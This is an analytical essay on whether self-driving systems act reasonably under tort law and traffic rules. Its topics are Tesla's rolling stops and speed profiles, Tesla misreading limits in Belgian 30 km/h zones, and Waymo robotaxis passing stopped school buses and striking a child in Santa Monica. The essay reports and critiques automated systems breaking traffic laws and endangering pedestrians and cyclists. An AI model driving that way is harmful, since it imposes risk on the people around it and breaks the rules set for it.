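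Later counts vary, partly because researchers chose different places and definitions. The same survey lists a 1986 study that counted only two-second stops and found that 24.1 percent of drivers stopped voluntarily. At four residential T-junctions, where the town had put up stop signs mainly to slow traffic, full stops fell from about 37 percent to 1 percent over 17 years. *Bicyclist Stop-as-Yield Law Analysis*, a review for NHTSA by Jackson, Barlow and colleagues (2024), cites a recent estimate that as few as 20 percent of drivers stop fully at all-way stops. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* found that nearly half of drivers treated stop signs as yield signs, but it covered only 37 stop signs, and the group ran it with a company that sells traffic cameras.

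A 1981 study in the Arizona survey, with 2,830 observations at 66 junctions, found more stop-sign violations where the main road carried little traffic. Violations at those junctions were even more common when drivers had a clear view. Drivers seem to treat the sign as an instruction to look and give way, and to stop when they see a reason to, so a planner that imitated them would also roll through stop signs.

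### Custom and the missing radios

If most drivers roll through stop signs, Tesla could argue that a car that does the same is as careful as people are. American courts' standard answer to this argument comes from another case about barges. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Weather forecasts had gone out by radio, and four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs' masters had missed the forecasts because their own radio sets were broken and the tugs' owner had supplied none.

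In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held tugs liable for lacking radios, even though few shipping companies supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand, who would write the *Carroll Towing* formula 15 years later, accepted that careful conduct is usually common conduct. But he wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required."

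The tugs' case was easier than that language suggests. The Second Circuit noted that tugs had no settled custom on radios, since some had them and others didn't, and it concluded that those who had thought them necessary were right. One could say the same of the minority of drivers who stop. But a radio was cheap and warned a master of dangers he could not learn of any other way. A driver who creeps up to an empty junction and looks both ways already has much of the protection that a full stop provides. Custom is therefore some evidence that a rolling stop is reasonable, though a jury may still find that it isn't.

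### When breaking the rule is negligence

The stop-sign law itself is a bigger obstacle. One night in 1915, a car hit a couple's buggy, which was traveling without the lights that New York law required, and killed the husband. His widow sued, and the trial judge told jurors that they could treat the missing lights as some evidence of his negligence or disregard them. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), the New York Court of Appeals ruled that this instruction was wrong. The legislature had required lights to protect other travelers, so leaving them off without an excuse was "negligence in itself", and jurors had no power to relax the duty.

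Under this approach, jurors can't consider how empty the junction looked. A stop sign protects the people crossing, and the defence can't argue that the failure to stop was an unavoidable accident if the software was designed to roll through. If a rolling car hit a cyclist, the first question, whether the conduct was careful, would be largely settled before trial.

The injured cyclist would still have to show that the failure to stop caused the collision. Judge Cardozo, who wrote the opinion, insisted that a driver without lights does not owe damages if lights would have made no difference. Likewise, if the cyclist rode into the side of the car and a full stop would not have prevented it, the failure to stop would not be grounds for damages. Cardozo also allowed that street lamps might be bright enough to replace a wagon's own lights, as "a kind of substituted performance", but the person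 who broke the law would have to prove it. Tesla might similarly argue that cameras covering every direction at once substitute for a full stop. It would also have a defense that the buggy driver lacked, because the human at the wheel was the legal driver.

### What three seconds are worth

Suppose there were no stop-sign law and a jury had only Judge Hand's formula, which sets the burden *B* against the probability *P* times the loss *L*. The precaution is the full stop. All the figures that follow are illustrative. Say that a stop costs three seconds, that the occupant's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, and that a typical injury at this speed does 200,000 dollars of harm. Then, in dollars,

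$$B = \frac{3}{3600} \times 20 \approx 0.0167$$

and the stop is worth making if

$$P > \frac{B}{L} = \frac{0.0167}{200{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{12{,}000{,}000}$$

Here *P* is the extra probability of injury from rolling instead of stopping. The break-even point is one additional injury in 12 million rolls, because those rolls save 10,000 hours, worth $200,000, which equals the cost of one injury. A reasonable driver stops if rolling causes one additional injury in 5 million rolls, but may roll if it causes one in 50 million.

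The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations show.

| Time saved by rolling | Harm per injury | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | $200,000 | 1 in 12 million |
| 1 second | $200,000 | 1 in 36 million |
| 3 seconds | $10 million (a death) | 1 in 600 million |

Estimating *P* takes data, and Tesla's statement that it knew of no crashes is not enough. The recall report does not give the number of rolling stops. On the generous assumption that all 53,822 cars had the feature from its first day and rolled through one sign every day until Tesla filed the report, they would have made about 25 million rolls. When an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper limit on its probability at about 3/*n*. After 25 million rolls without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as one in 8 million, which is above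 the break-even point. Tesla would have needed about 36 million injury-free rolls to rule out a rate above break-even, and the real total was probably far below 25 million, because the feature began with a small group of early testers. Human drivers were also supervising and could have braked in time, so even a clean record would have reflected the car and its driver together.

### The case for the roll

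Tesla's conditions were stricter than those most people apply. At 5.6 mph, a car that brakes half a second after spotting someone can stop in roughly 2 meters on a dry road. Unlike the drivers in Feest's study, Tesla's system never rolled at 10 mph or more. Some evidence also suggests that rolling doesn't cause most crashes at stop signs. The Arizona survey quotes a study of rural junctions in Kansas where the main problem was drivers who entered the major road without seeing oncoming vehicles or judging their speed correctly, which can happen even after a full stop. Those junctions had stop signs on only two sides, though, so the finding may not apply to the all-way stops where Tesla allowed rolls.

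The best evidence comes from cyclists. In 1982 Idaho began letting them treat a stop sign as a yield sign, a maneuver now known as the Idaho stop. A cyclist must slow to a reasonable speed, give way to anyone close enough to be an immediate hazard, and stop if safety requires it. The idea came from Carl Bianchi, a keen cyclist who worked in the legislature. He and his colleagues thought the courts were wasting time on "technical violations". By 2022 eight more states and Washington, DC, had similar laws.

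NHTSA's *Bicyclist “Stop-As-Yield” Laws and Safety Fact Sheet*, published a month after the 2023 Tesla recall, is favorable to these laws. Cyclist injuries in Idaho fell by 14.5 percent in the year after the state adopted its law. In Delaware, crashes involving cyclists at stop-sign junctions fell by 23 percent in the 30 months after the state adopted a similar law, compared with the 30 months before. These before-and-after comparisons cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in how many people cycled.

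To try to deal with that problem, Jackson and colleagues paired four cities where such a law had taken effect with nearby cities where the law had not changed. They compared crashes in the two years before and after, adjusting for the volume of cars and bicycles. The laws were associated with lower crash rates, most clearly at suburban stop signs and urban traffic lights. Injuries were no less severe, and cyclists did not seem to become more reckless. The researchers caution that the follow-up was short and that the design can't prove that the laws caused the difference. A comparison of whole states found no significant change in cyclist crashes. The evidence is fairly good that the Idaho stop does no harm, and weaker that it makes cycling safer.

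The case for letting cyclists roll through stop signs applies only partly to a two-ton car. NHTSA points out that cyclists have more incentive to yield because they are the ones likely to get hurt. A Tesla's occupants are well protected, and most of the danger falls on people outside. Stopping also takes physical effort for a cyclist, while a driver only has to press a pedal. In Hand's terms, the cyclist faces a larger burden and threatens others with a smaller loss, so a roll that is reasonable on a bicycle may not be in a car. Idaho's legislature also changed its rule publicly, while Tesla programmed an exception to a rule that was still in force.

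### What the car fails to see

Tesla's conditions for a rolling stop depended on what the car detected. If the software missed an approaching cyclist, the condition about cyclists would be met and the car would roll, so the feature offered the least protection when the car had made a mistake. A full stop gives the cameras and the supervising human another second or two to spot the cyclist. The software also had to recognize that the junction was an all-way stop. If it mistook a two-way stop for an all-way stop, the car could roll into the path of drivers who had no stop sign. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher in 2023 that "Cameras can miss a lot of things" and doubted that an update could fix every fault NHTSA had found.

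The effect on other people is harder to judge. NHTSA objected in 2023 to cars crossing junctions in an "unlawful or unpredictable manner". A pedestrian may wait for a car to stop before stepping off the curb, and a car that keeps creeping forward doesn't give her a clear signal. But most drivers roll, so people at junctions may already expect it. Expectations can also change with the law. Oregon State University researchers put 60 people in linked driving and cycling simulators at a four-way stop. After participants learned about a law that lets cyclists make rolling stops, cyclists went through faster, and drivers approached at a similar speed or more slowly. Those drivers had been told what to expect, unlike the people around Teslas.

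A human driver who rolls through a stop sign decides for one car at one junction. Someone who rolled through ten signs a day for fifty years, at the break-even rate of one injury in 12 million rolls, would have about a 1.5 percent chance of ever injuring anyone. At the same rate, 53,822 cars that each rolled once a day would injure someone about every seven months, and the 362,758 cars in the second recall would do so about once a month. The formula gives the same result for each roll, because the time saved grows in proportion to the injuries. But the company, unlike the driver, can expect injuries and can record every roll and near miss, so it has little excuse for not measuring *P*. A software error also repeats in every car that encounters the same situation until the company sends out an update.

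## Driving at the speed of traffic when it exceeds the limit

Defenders of a rolling stop argue that it does little harm. Drivers who speed with the traffic can make the stronger argument that obeying the limit may be more dangerous than breaking it. Suppose most cars on a highway with a 65 mph limit travel at 72. A car that holds 65 forces the drivers behind it to overtake or slow down, but it can match the traffic only by breaking the law for the whole trip.

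### What the companies allow

In August 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving project, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph. He said that when surrounding cars were speeding, going more slowly could be dangerous, according to the BBC's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*. ITS International's *Google’s self-driving cars can ‘exceed the speed limit to aid safety’* (2014) reported that he based this on research. Britain's transport department responded that speed limits would still apply to driverless cars. Google's project later became Waymo, but a statement about 2014 prototypes is poor evidence of how Waymo's robotaxis treat the limit today.

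Google's policy capped how far the car could exceed the limit and let it speed only when the traffic did. Tesla leaves more to the driver. Until October 2025, drivers in the United States could set exactly how far Full Self-Driving (FSD) might exceed the limit. Version 14 replaced that number with a choice of named profiles. More assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed, according to the release notes reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025). The chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* in Tesla's owner's manual describes five profiles.

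| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, adjusted to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

A later copy of Tesla's manual changes Sloth's description to "at or below the speed limit". Of the five profile descriptions, only Sloth's mentions the limit, and none includes a maximum speed. The car's speed also depends on posted limits, the speed of nearby vehicles and past data from other Teslas, so what Tesla drivers usually do on a road can influence how fast the next Tesla goes. The system therefore targets preferences, but they come from drivers instead of raters. Tesla's release notes, copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7*, warn that the chosen speed may differ from the limit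 and that the driver is responsible for it at all times.

European drivers don't get these profiles. According to World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*, they have Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts to the traffic, and Speed Offset, which allows speeds above the limit. Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's request to cut this margin from the original 50 percent to 10 percent. In a 30 km/h zone, that lowers the highest permitted speed from 45 km/h to 33. Google's margin was a fixed 10 mph, which came to about 15 percent on a 65 mph highway but 40 percent on a 25 mph street, where people are more likely to be walking.

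### Tesla's case for exceeding the limit

To sell the system in Europe, Tesla had to request exemptions from a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. One exemption, requested in Tesla's *Article 39*, would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

Tesla supported the request with 708 random samples from its engineering cars in Europe. In every sample, the car was exceeding the speed limit its software had determined, and at least one other vehicle was traveling in the same direction ahead of or behind it. After Tesla excluded slow traffic, 680 samples remained. In 98 percent of them, the car was at or below the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it was above the median but never faster than the fastest of those vehicles.

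These samples show that when a Tesla exceeds the limit near other vehicles, those vehicles are usually going at least as fast. They can't show that keeping up is safer, because Tesla didn't compare the collisions of cars that kept up with those of cars that stayed within the limit. The way Tesla chose the samples also makes its result more likely. A car following another in the same lane can't go faster than it for long. If the only vehicle detected is stuck behind the Tesla, its speed depends on the Tesla's.

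Tesla also argues that following surrounding traffic can correct for the software having the wrong limit. If the software reads 30 km/h on a road where the limit is 50, matching traffic at 50 is legal and sensible. But if it correctly reads 50 and everyone else is doing 60, matching them is speeding. Tesla measured speeds against the limit the software had determined, so its figures don't distinguish the two cases, and some of the 680 cars may not have been speeding.

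Tesla's broader safety figures don't settle the question either. In North America, Teslas using FSD had major collision rates 40 to 69 percent lower than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and drivers choose when to use the system. Even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of the whole system, including its braking and lane changes, rather than its speed alone.

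### When the car has the wrong limit

In July 2026 testers from johanna.be, a Brussels nonprofit that advocates for pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km with FSD over three days, mostly on low-speed streets. The group's summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), reports that the car exceeded the limit in 55 percent of the 30 km/h segments tested in the Brussels region. It averaged 44 km/h in those segments. In 20 km/h residential zones, it exceeded the limit in 42 percent of cases.

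Keeping up with other cars is unlikely to be the main explanation for the speeding. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the screen displayed the wrong limit in 90 percent of the 30 km/h zones. Often the car recognized a 30 km/h sign and then showed the driver a limit of 50. A car doing 44 in what its software treats as a 50 zone is applying the wrong limit rather than exceeding the limit to keep up with traffic.

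A car going 44 km/h is much more dangerous to a pedestrian than one going 30. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², stops from 30 km/h in about 13 meters. Starting from 44 km/h, the same driver has barely begun to brake after 13 meters and is still going about 42 km/h when the car hits a person standing there. The group cites World Health Organization data suggesting that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30.

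An advocacy group ran the study over a short period, on streets it chose. Its summary does not compare the car with human drivers on the same streets, so the figures don't show whether FSD speeds more than people do. The group did praise the car for being cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and for often yielding to them. Raters watching clips of these drives might well give them good scores, because courtesy is easy to see and the annotators in *The Reasonable Crowd* found speed hard to judge from video.

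Tesla's own tests produced very different results. In six other European cities, its cars passed 196 of 199 tests on "living streets", where pedestrians have priority, and 649 of 652 in school zones. But a car passed unless the safety driver took over. Safety drivers were supposed to take over to prevent traffic violations as well as danger, but any speeding they missed or tolerated would have counted as a pass. The tests ended in November 2025, well before the Belgian drives, so the software may have changed in between.

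The new 10 percent margin would do little to fix this fault if the software applies the margin to whatever limit it has determined. If it mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone, the rule would still allow the car to drive at 55 km/h.

### Is it safer to keep up?

The idea that slow cars are dangerous comes largely from a 1964 study by David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads. Solomon compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers in crashes on main rural highways with the speeds of ordinary traffic on the same roads. Crash rates were lowest for cars near the average speed and higher for much slower and much faster cars, forming a U-shaped curve. Solomon also found that crashes became more severe as speed rose.

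Driving slower or faster than surrounding traffic could plausibly raise the risk of a crash because it leads to more overtaking. Suppose a highway carries 30 cars per mile in one direction, all doing 72 mph. A car that holds 65 is overtaken about 32 times in ten miles, and each time someone might misjudge the gap. If it sped up to 72, no one would overtake it. In 1971 the engineer Ezra Hauer showed that a car traveling at the median speed is involved in the fewest overtakings. If overtaking caused most crashes, a plot of crash rate against speed would therefore be U-shaped.

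But many of Solomon's slow cars may have been slow because they were turning or approaching a junction. Researchers in Indiana later used sensors in the road to measure speeds. When they left out crashes involving turning vehicles, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared. The risk from turning doesn't apply to a driver who holds a steady 65.

The speeds of the crashed cars were also partly guesswork, because they came from accident reports. Suppose that 2 percent of all cars are very slow and that every car has the same risk. Of 1,000 crashed cars, 20 should be very slow. If errors in the reports put 3 percent of the other 980 in the slow group, that group grows to about 49, and slow driving looks more than twice as dangerous as it is. Similar errors inflate the apparent risk of very fast driving, so errors alone can create a U-shaped curve.

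An Adelaide study published in 1997 by Craig Kloeden and colleagues avoided both problems. They reconstructed the speeds of 151 cars in injury crashes from physical evidence, excluding cars that had slowed to turn, and compared them with 604 cars that had passed the same places at similar times without crashing. Above the 60 km/h limit, the risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with every additional 5 km/h. Slower cars had no extra risk. City streets in Adelaide differ from American freeways, but the team's later study of rural roads found no extra risk for slower cars either.

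Other researchers have looked at the speed of traffic as a whole. The power model, developed by the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, relates the number of fatal crashes *F* on a road to the mean speed *v* of its traffic:

$$\frac{F_2}{F_1} = \left(\frac{v_2}{v_1}\right)^4$$

With an exponent of 4, a rise in mean speed from 65 to 70 mph increases fatal crashes by about 34.5 percent, since (70/65)⁴ ≈ 1.345. In a 2009 reanalysis, Rune Elvik estimated the exponent at 4.1 for rural roads and freeways but 2.6 for urban roads. With the lower exponent, the same proportional rise in speed increases fatal crashes by about 21 percent.

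The model uses only the mean speed of traffic, so it can't show that a driver who goes from 65 to 70 mph is 34.5 percent more likely to be in a fatal crash. If one of 1,000 cars on a road speeds up by 5 mph, the mean rises by 0.005 mph whether that car is catching up with the others or pulling away from them. The model therefore predicts practically the same effect in both cases and can't resolve the dispute over whether they differ.

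If two cars start braking equally hard at the same point, one from 65 mph and the other from 70, the faster one is still going 26 mph where the slower one stops. Speeding up to match traffic may prevent some overtaking crashes, but make other crashes harder to avoid and more severe. The Australian results suggest that a car going 65 among cars going 72 is probably no more likely to crash than one that speeds up to match them. The argument for matching traffic is stronger when the gap is large, as with a car going 40 on a fast freeway, but obeying the limit rarely creates a gap that large.

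The traffic-wide model is more useful to a company that controls many cars. Suppose traffic averages 70 mph and a tenth of the cars slow to 65. The mean falls to 69.5, and the model predicts about 2.8 percent fewer fatal crashes, assuming the wider spread of speeds doesn't cause additional ones. Drivers stuck behind the slower cars would lower the mean further. A fleet that matches traffic gives up this benefit and adds to the traffic that other drivers feel they must match.

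### Speed limits and slow drivers

California drivers must obey both the state's 65 mph maximum and its ban on driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions. The ban may require a driver to slow to 30 mph in thick fog, but it does not justify driving 72 mph on a clear day. Traffic can also require a lower speed, but it does not raise the maximum.

Section 22400 of the California Vehicle Code prohibits driving so slowly as to block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, except where the reduced speed is necessary for safety or to comply with the law. The exception covers a driver doing 65 where the maximum is 65, even if traffic is moving faster. Section 21654 requires vehicles moving slower than the normal speed of traffic to keep to the right, except when overtaking or turning left. A self-driving car can obey both sections and the speed limit by holding 65 in the right-hand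 lane.

As with rolling stops, the fact that most drivers speed is only evidence of custom, so to avoid a finding of negligence, a driver needs a better reason for breaking the limit.

### Tedla v. Ellman and excused violations

One Sunday evening in December, Anna Tedla and her brother, John Bachek, were walking along Sunrise Highway on Long Island, pushing baby carriages full of junk they had collected. There was no footpath, and the grass median was soft. New York law required pedestrians to walk on the left, facing oncoming traffic. Tedla and Bachek walked on the right because traffic was heavy on the left and light on the right. A driver named Ellman hit them from behind, injuring Tedla and killing Bachek.

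In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), Ellman argued that the pedestrians had broken the law and were therefore negligent, but the New York Court of Appeals disagreed. Judge Lehman reasoned that the legislature had made the rule to protect pedestrians and could not have meant to force them into greater danger. Walking on the left was an old rule of the road with recognized exceptions, and the statute had not abolished them. Two judges dissented, relying on *Martin v. Herzog*, the case of the buggy without lights. Lehman distinguished that case because lights on a buggy protect travelers regardless of traffic, while the safer side of a road depends on where the cars are.

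Lawyers call a breach like Tedla's an excused violation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* recognizes several excuses, including that the person could not reasonably have known that the rule applied. The most relevant excuse here is that complying would have created a greater risk of physical harm to the person who broke the rule or to others. The excuse concerns negligence, so a driver who has it may still get a speeding ticket.

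A speed limit is like the rule requiring lights on the buggy, because a lower speed gives a driver more time to stop in almost any traffic. It is also like the pedestrian rule, because some of the danger of going slowly depends on what other cars are doing. A driver who argued only that everyone was doing 72 would probably lose. Tedla could point to the traffic on that road that evening and had no safe and lawful alternative, whereas the speeding driver could usually have moved to the right-hand lane and held 65. Comparing the two speeds also means counting the risk to people the car might hit, not only to its occupants.

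Speeding is easier to excuse during a merge. Suppose a car on a short ramp must join traffic moving at 72 mph where the limit is 65. There is a gap ahead of a truck, but entering it at 65 would force the truck to brake hard, so the driver briefly accelerates to 72, takes the gap and then slows to 65. If waiting for another gap would have meant stopping at the end of the ramp, a court could plausibly find that speeding was the safer choice. Someone who cruises at 72 for the next hour doesn't have that excuse, although both drivers could say they were matching the traffic.

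A designer could write that exception into software by letting the car exceed the limit only when it has found no lawful option with a lower risk, and only until that changes. Law reformers in Britain have also considered whether automated vehicles should sometimes be allowed to exceed limits. Tesla's Standard profile applies a broader rule, because it adjusts to the flow of traffic whether or not a slower speed would be dangerous. The Mad Max profile is even harder to excuse, because drivers choose it to go faster than the milder profiles would. Tesla's use of Sloth as the default also weakens the safety argument, because Sloth would be a strange choice if obeying the limit were generally more dangerous than keeping up with traffic.

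### Who answers for the speed

Several European governments have approved Tesla's system, reasoning that the driver remains in charge. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry told Reuters that the driver "remains 100% responsible", as Claims Journal reported in *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). An Estonian official gave a similar reason but conceded that speeding was still a concern.

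The Swedish Transport Administration disagreed, recommending in a letter of April 30 that Europe reject the system unless Tesla removed the function that lets drivers set speeds above the limit. The agency warned that allowing automated systems to break speed limits could undermine road safety and the law on vehicle automation, according to GoAuto's *Sweden opposes Tesla FSD technology* (2026). Sweden's government has since backed EU-wide approval of such systems, as quoted in Basenor's *Tesla Drops Massive FSD Safety Dataset Ahead of Oct 6 EU Vote* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning organization, argues in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the function is already illegal. According to the council's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states may vote on December 15, and Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

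Relying on the driver works best when the driver knows what the car is doing wrong. Someone who sets an offset above the limit has chosen to speed and can hardly blame the software. A driver whose screen shows 50 in a 30 zone, however, might plead ignorance of the true limit. That excuse would be weak if there was a 30 sign beside the road, because a careful driver reads signs. But Tesla designed the display, and a display that contradicts the signs makes careful supervision harder.

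In the United States, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 that covers about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, the same one in which it asked about stop signs. According to *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' software under investigation for traffic safety violations* (O'Kane, 2025), the agency had more than 50 reports of cars running red lights or crossing into the wrong lane, and four of these violations led to injuries. A car doesn't need to run a red light to match the speed of traffic, so the investigation has little bearing on whether keeping up is safe.

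A newer inquiry does concern speed. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries. The agency opened a review on October 9 to decide whether the petition justified a full investigation. It had not decided by October 13, when Claims Journal published *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

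School zones are difficult for a self-driving car because the lower limit often applies only at certain times. These time-restricted limits caused FSD trouble in a 100-day test in Australia (University of Queensland, 2026). Other traffic is an unreliable guide there, since a car that follows drivers who missed the sign will repeat their mistake. The petition concerns cars driving with the automated driving system engaged, so Tesla can't answer, as it does for FSD, that a human driver is responsible for the speed.

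## Robotaxis near schools and the modelling of a careful driver

In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped to load or unload children, which is illegal even when the road looks empty. In Santa Monica, one hit a nine-year-old girl near a school while traveling 8 mph below the speed limit. Unlike the bus incidents, which are about obeying a traffic rule, the collision raises a question of reasonable care, because a careful driver may slow down near children even when the posted limit doesn't require it.

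### Passing stopped school buses

In Texas, a driver who meets a school bus showing its stop signals must stop and stay stopped, whether or not the driver can see a child.

NHTSA opened its first inquiry on October 17, 2025, after video emerged of an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, turned left around it and drove past its stop arm. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

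Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars and Atlanta's public schools documented six, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were traveling to and from school. Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to ask whether Waymo would comply. By early January, Austin's count had risen to 20, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

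Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October and updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. On December 10 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

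In the filing, Waymo concedes that driving past a stopped bus may be riskier than staying put, but points out that the car's sensors for detecting people worked throughout. This argument resembles the "substituted performance" Judge Cardozo discussed in *Martin v. Herzog*, where street lamps might have substituted for a wagon's missing lights. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Such figures are evidence of custom but wouldn't excuse a breach.

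Waymos continued to pass school buses after the update. On January 12, 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, uses video to reconstruct what followed. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

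The November update could not have prevented this violation, because the car had stopped correctly and a human remote agent then gave it the wrong answer. If the car had hit a student, a court could have asked whether a reasonably careful person would have answered as the agent did, and whether Waymo should have let one remote answer override a lawful stop. A planner that imitated the other five vehicles would also have learned to pass the bus.

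The NTSB began investigating the Austin incidents in January. The board cannot enforce its recommendations, but companies usually adopt them, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Its preliminary account of March 3 did not determine the cause, and it is now also investigating a Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

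On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents that NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has not made the total public, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The fix clearly did not end the violations, but their rate may have fallen, since the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period since the fix has been much longer.

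Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, but Koopman roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they commit perhaps ten times as many school-bus violations as people do. A different rough calculation favors Waymo. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, cites a survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passings a year. Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, so that is about one illegal passing per 80,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet covering two million miles a week would illegally pass about 25 buses every week. Schools in Austin and Atlanta counted a total of 26 cases over several months. But they could count only the cases they noticed, and Waymo also operates in other cities. A fair comparison needs data on how often Waymos met a stopped bus, which NHTSA asked the company for in December 2025.

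### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, turned left and drove north along 24th Street with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a girl got out of the last one and hurried across the street between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), police said first responders had not reported any injuries.

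The limit at that spot was 25 mph, but the car had just left a 15 mph school zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site. The NTSB has not published the car's speed as it left that zone. A car doing 15 mph there could have reached 17 mph with ordinary acceleration before it had to brake, so the known figures are consistent with lawful driving but don't prove it.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

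The claim is plausible, though limited. If both drivers brake at 7.6 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 3.3 m and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes about 1.2 m. The human in Waymo's comparison therefore starts braking about 2.1 m later. At 17 mph a car covers that distance in 0.28 seconds, and a computer could easily react that much sooner than a person.

NHTSA's inquiry, opened on January 28, also concerns what happened before the girl appeared. According to NHTSA, the car was within two blocks of an elementary school during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the Waymo "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings. It is examining the car's behavior near schools, including whether it obeys speed limits, whereas the petition about Tesla's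 robotaxis alleges only that they exceed posted limits. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes NHTSA's questions about how Waymo's cars identify school zones and groups of children, but not the answers. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has announced a conclusion.

### Building a benchmark driver

The fully attentive human in Waymo's statement is a benchmark driver, a mathematical model of a person's response to danger. To build one, engineers decide what the driver notices, how long it takes to react and how hard it brakes. They then reconstruct a dangerous encounter in simulation, put the model in the car's place and record whether it crashes and at what speed.

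The model Waymo used in Santa Monica is presumably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025), a paper mostly by Waymo researchers, describes it as representing how well a human avoids a collision when sober and watching the danger. Most drivers sometimes check their phones, get tired or turn to speak to a passenger, so a car that matches NIEON responds better than drivers do on average, just as the reasonable person is more careful than the average person.

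Regulators have also modelled a careful driver as a benchmark. United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along its lane on highways. Where the regulation sets no more specific condition, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could. An annex gives two models of such a driver to help decide whether a collision was preventable. They cover three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes, or the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one. In both models, the driver can brake but not steer.

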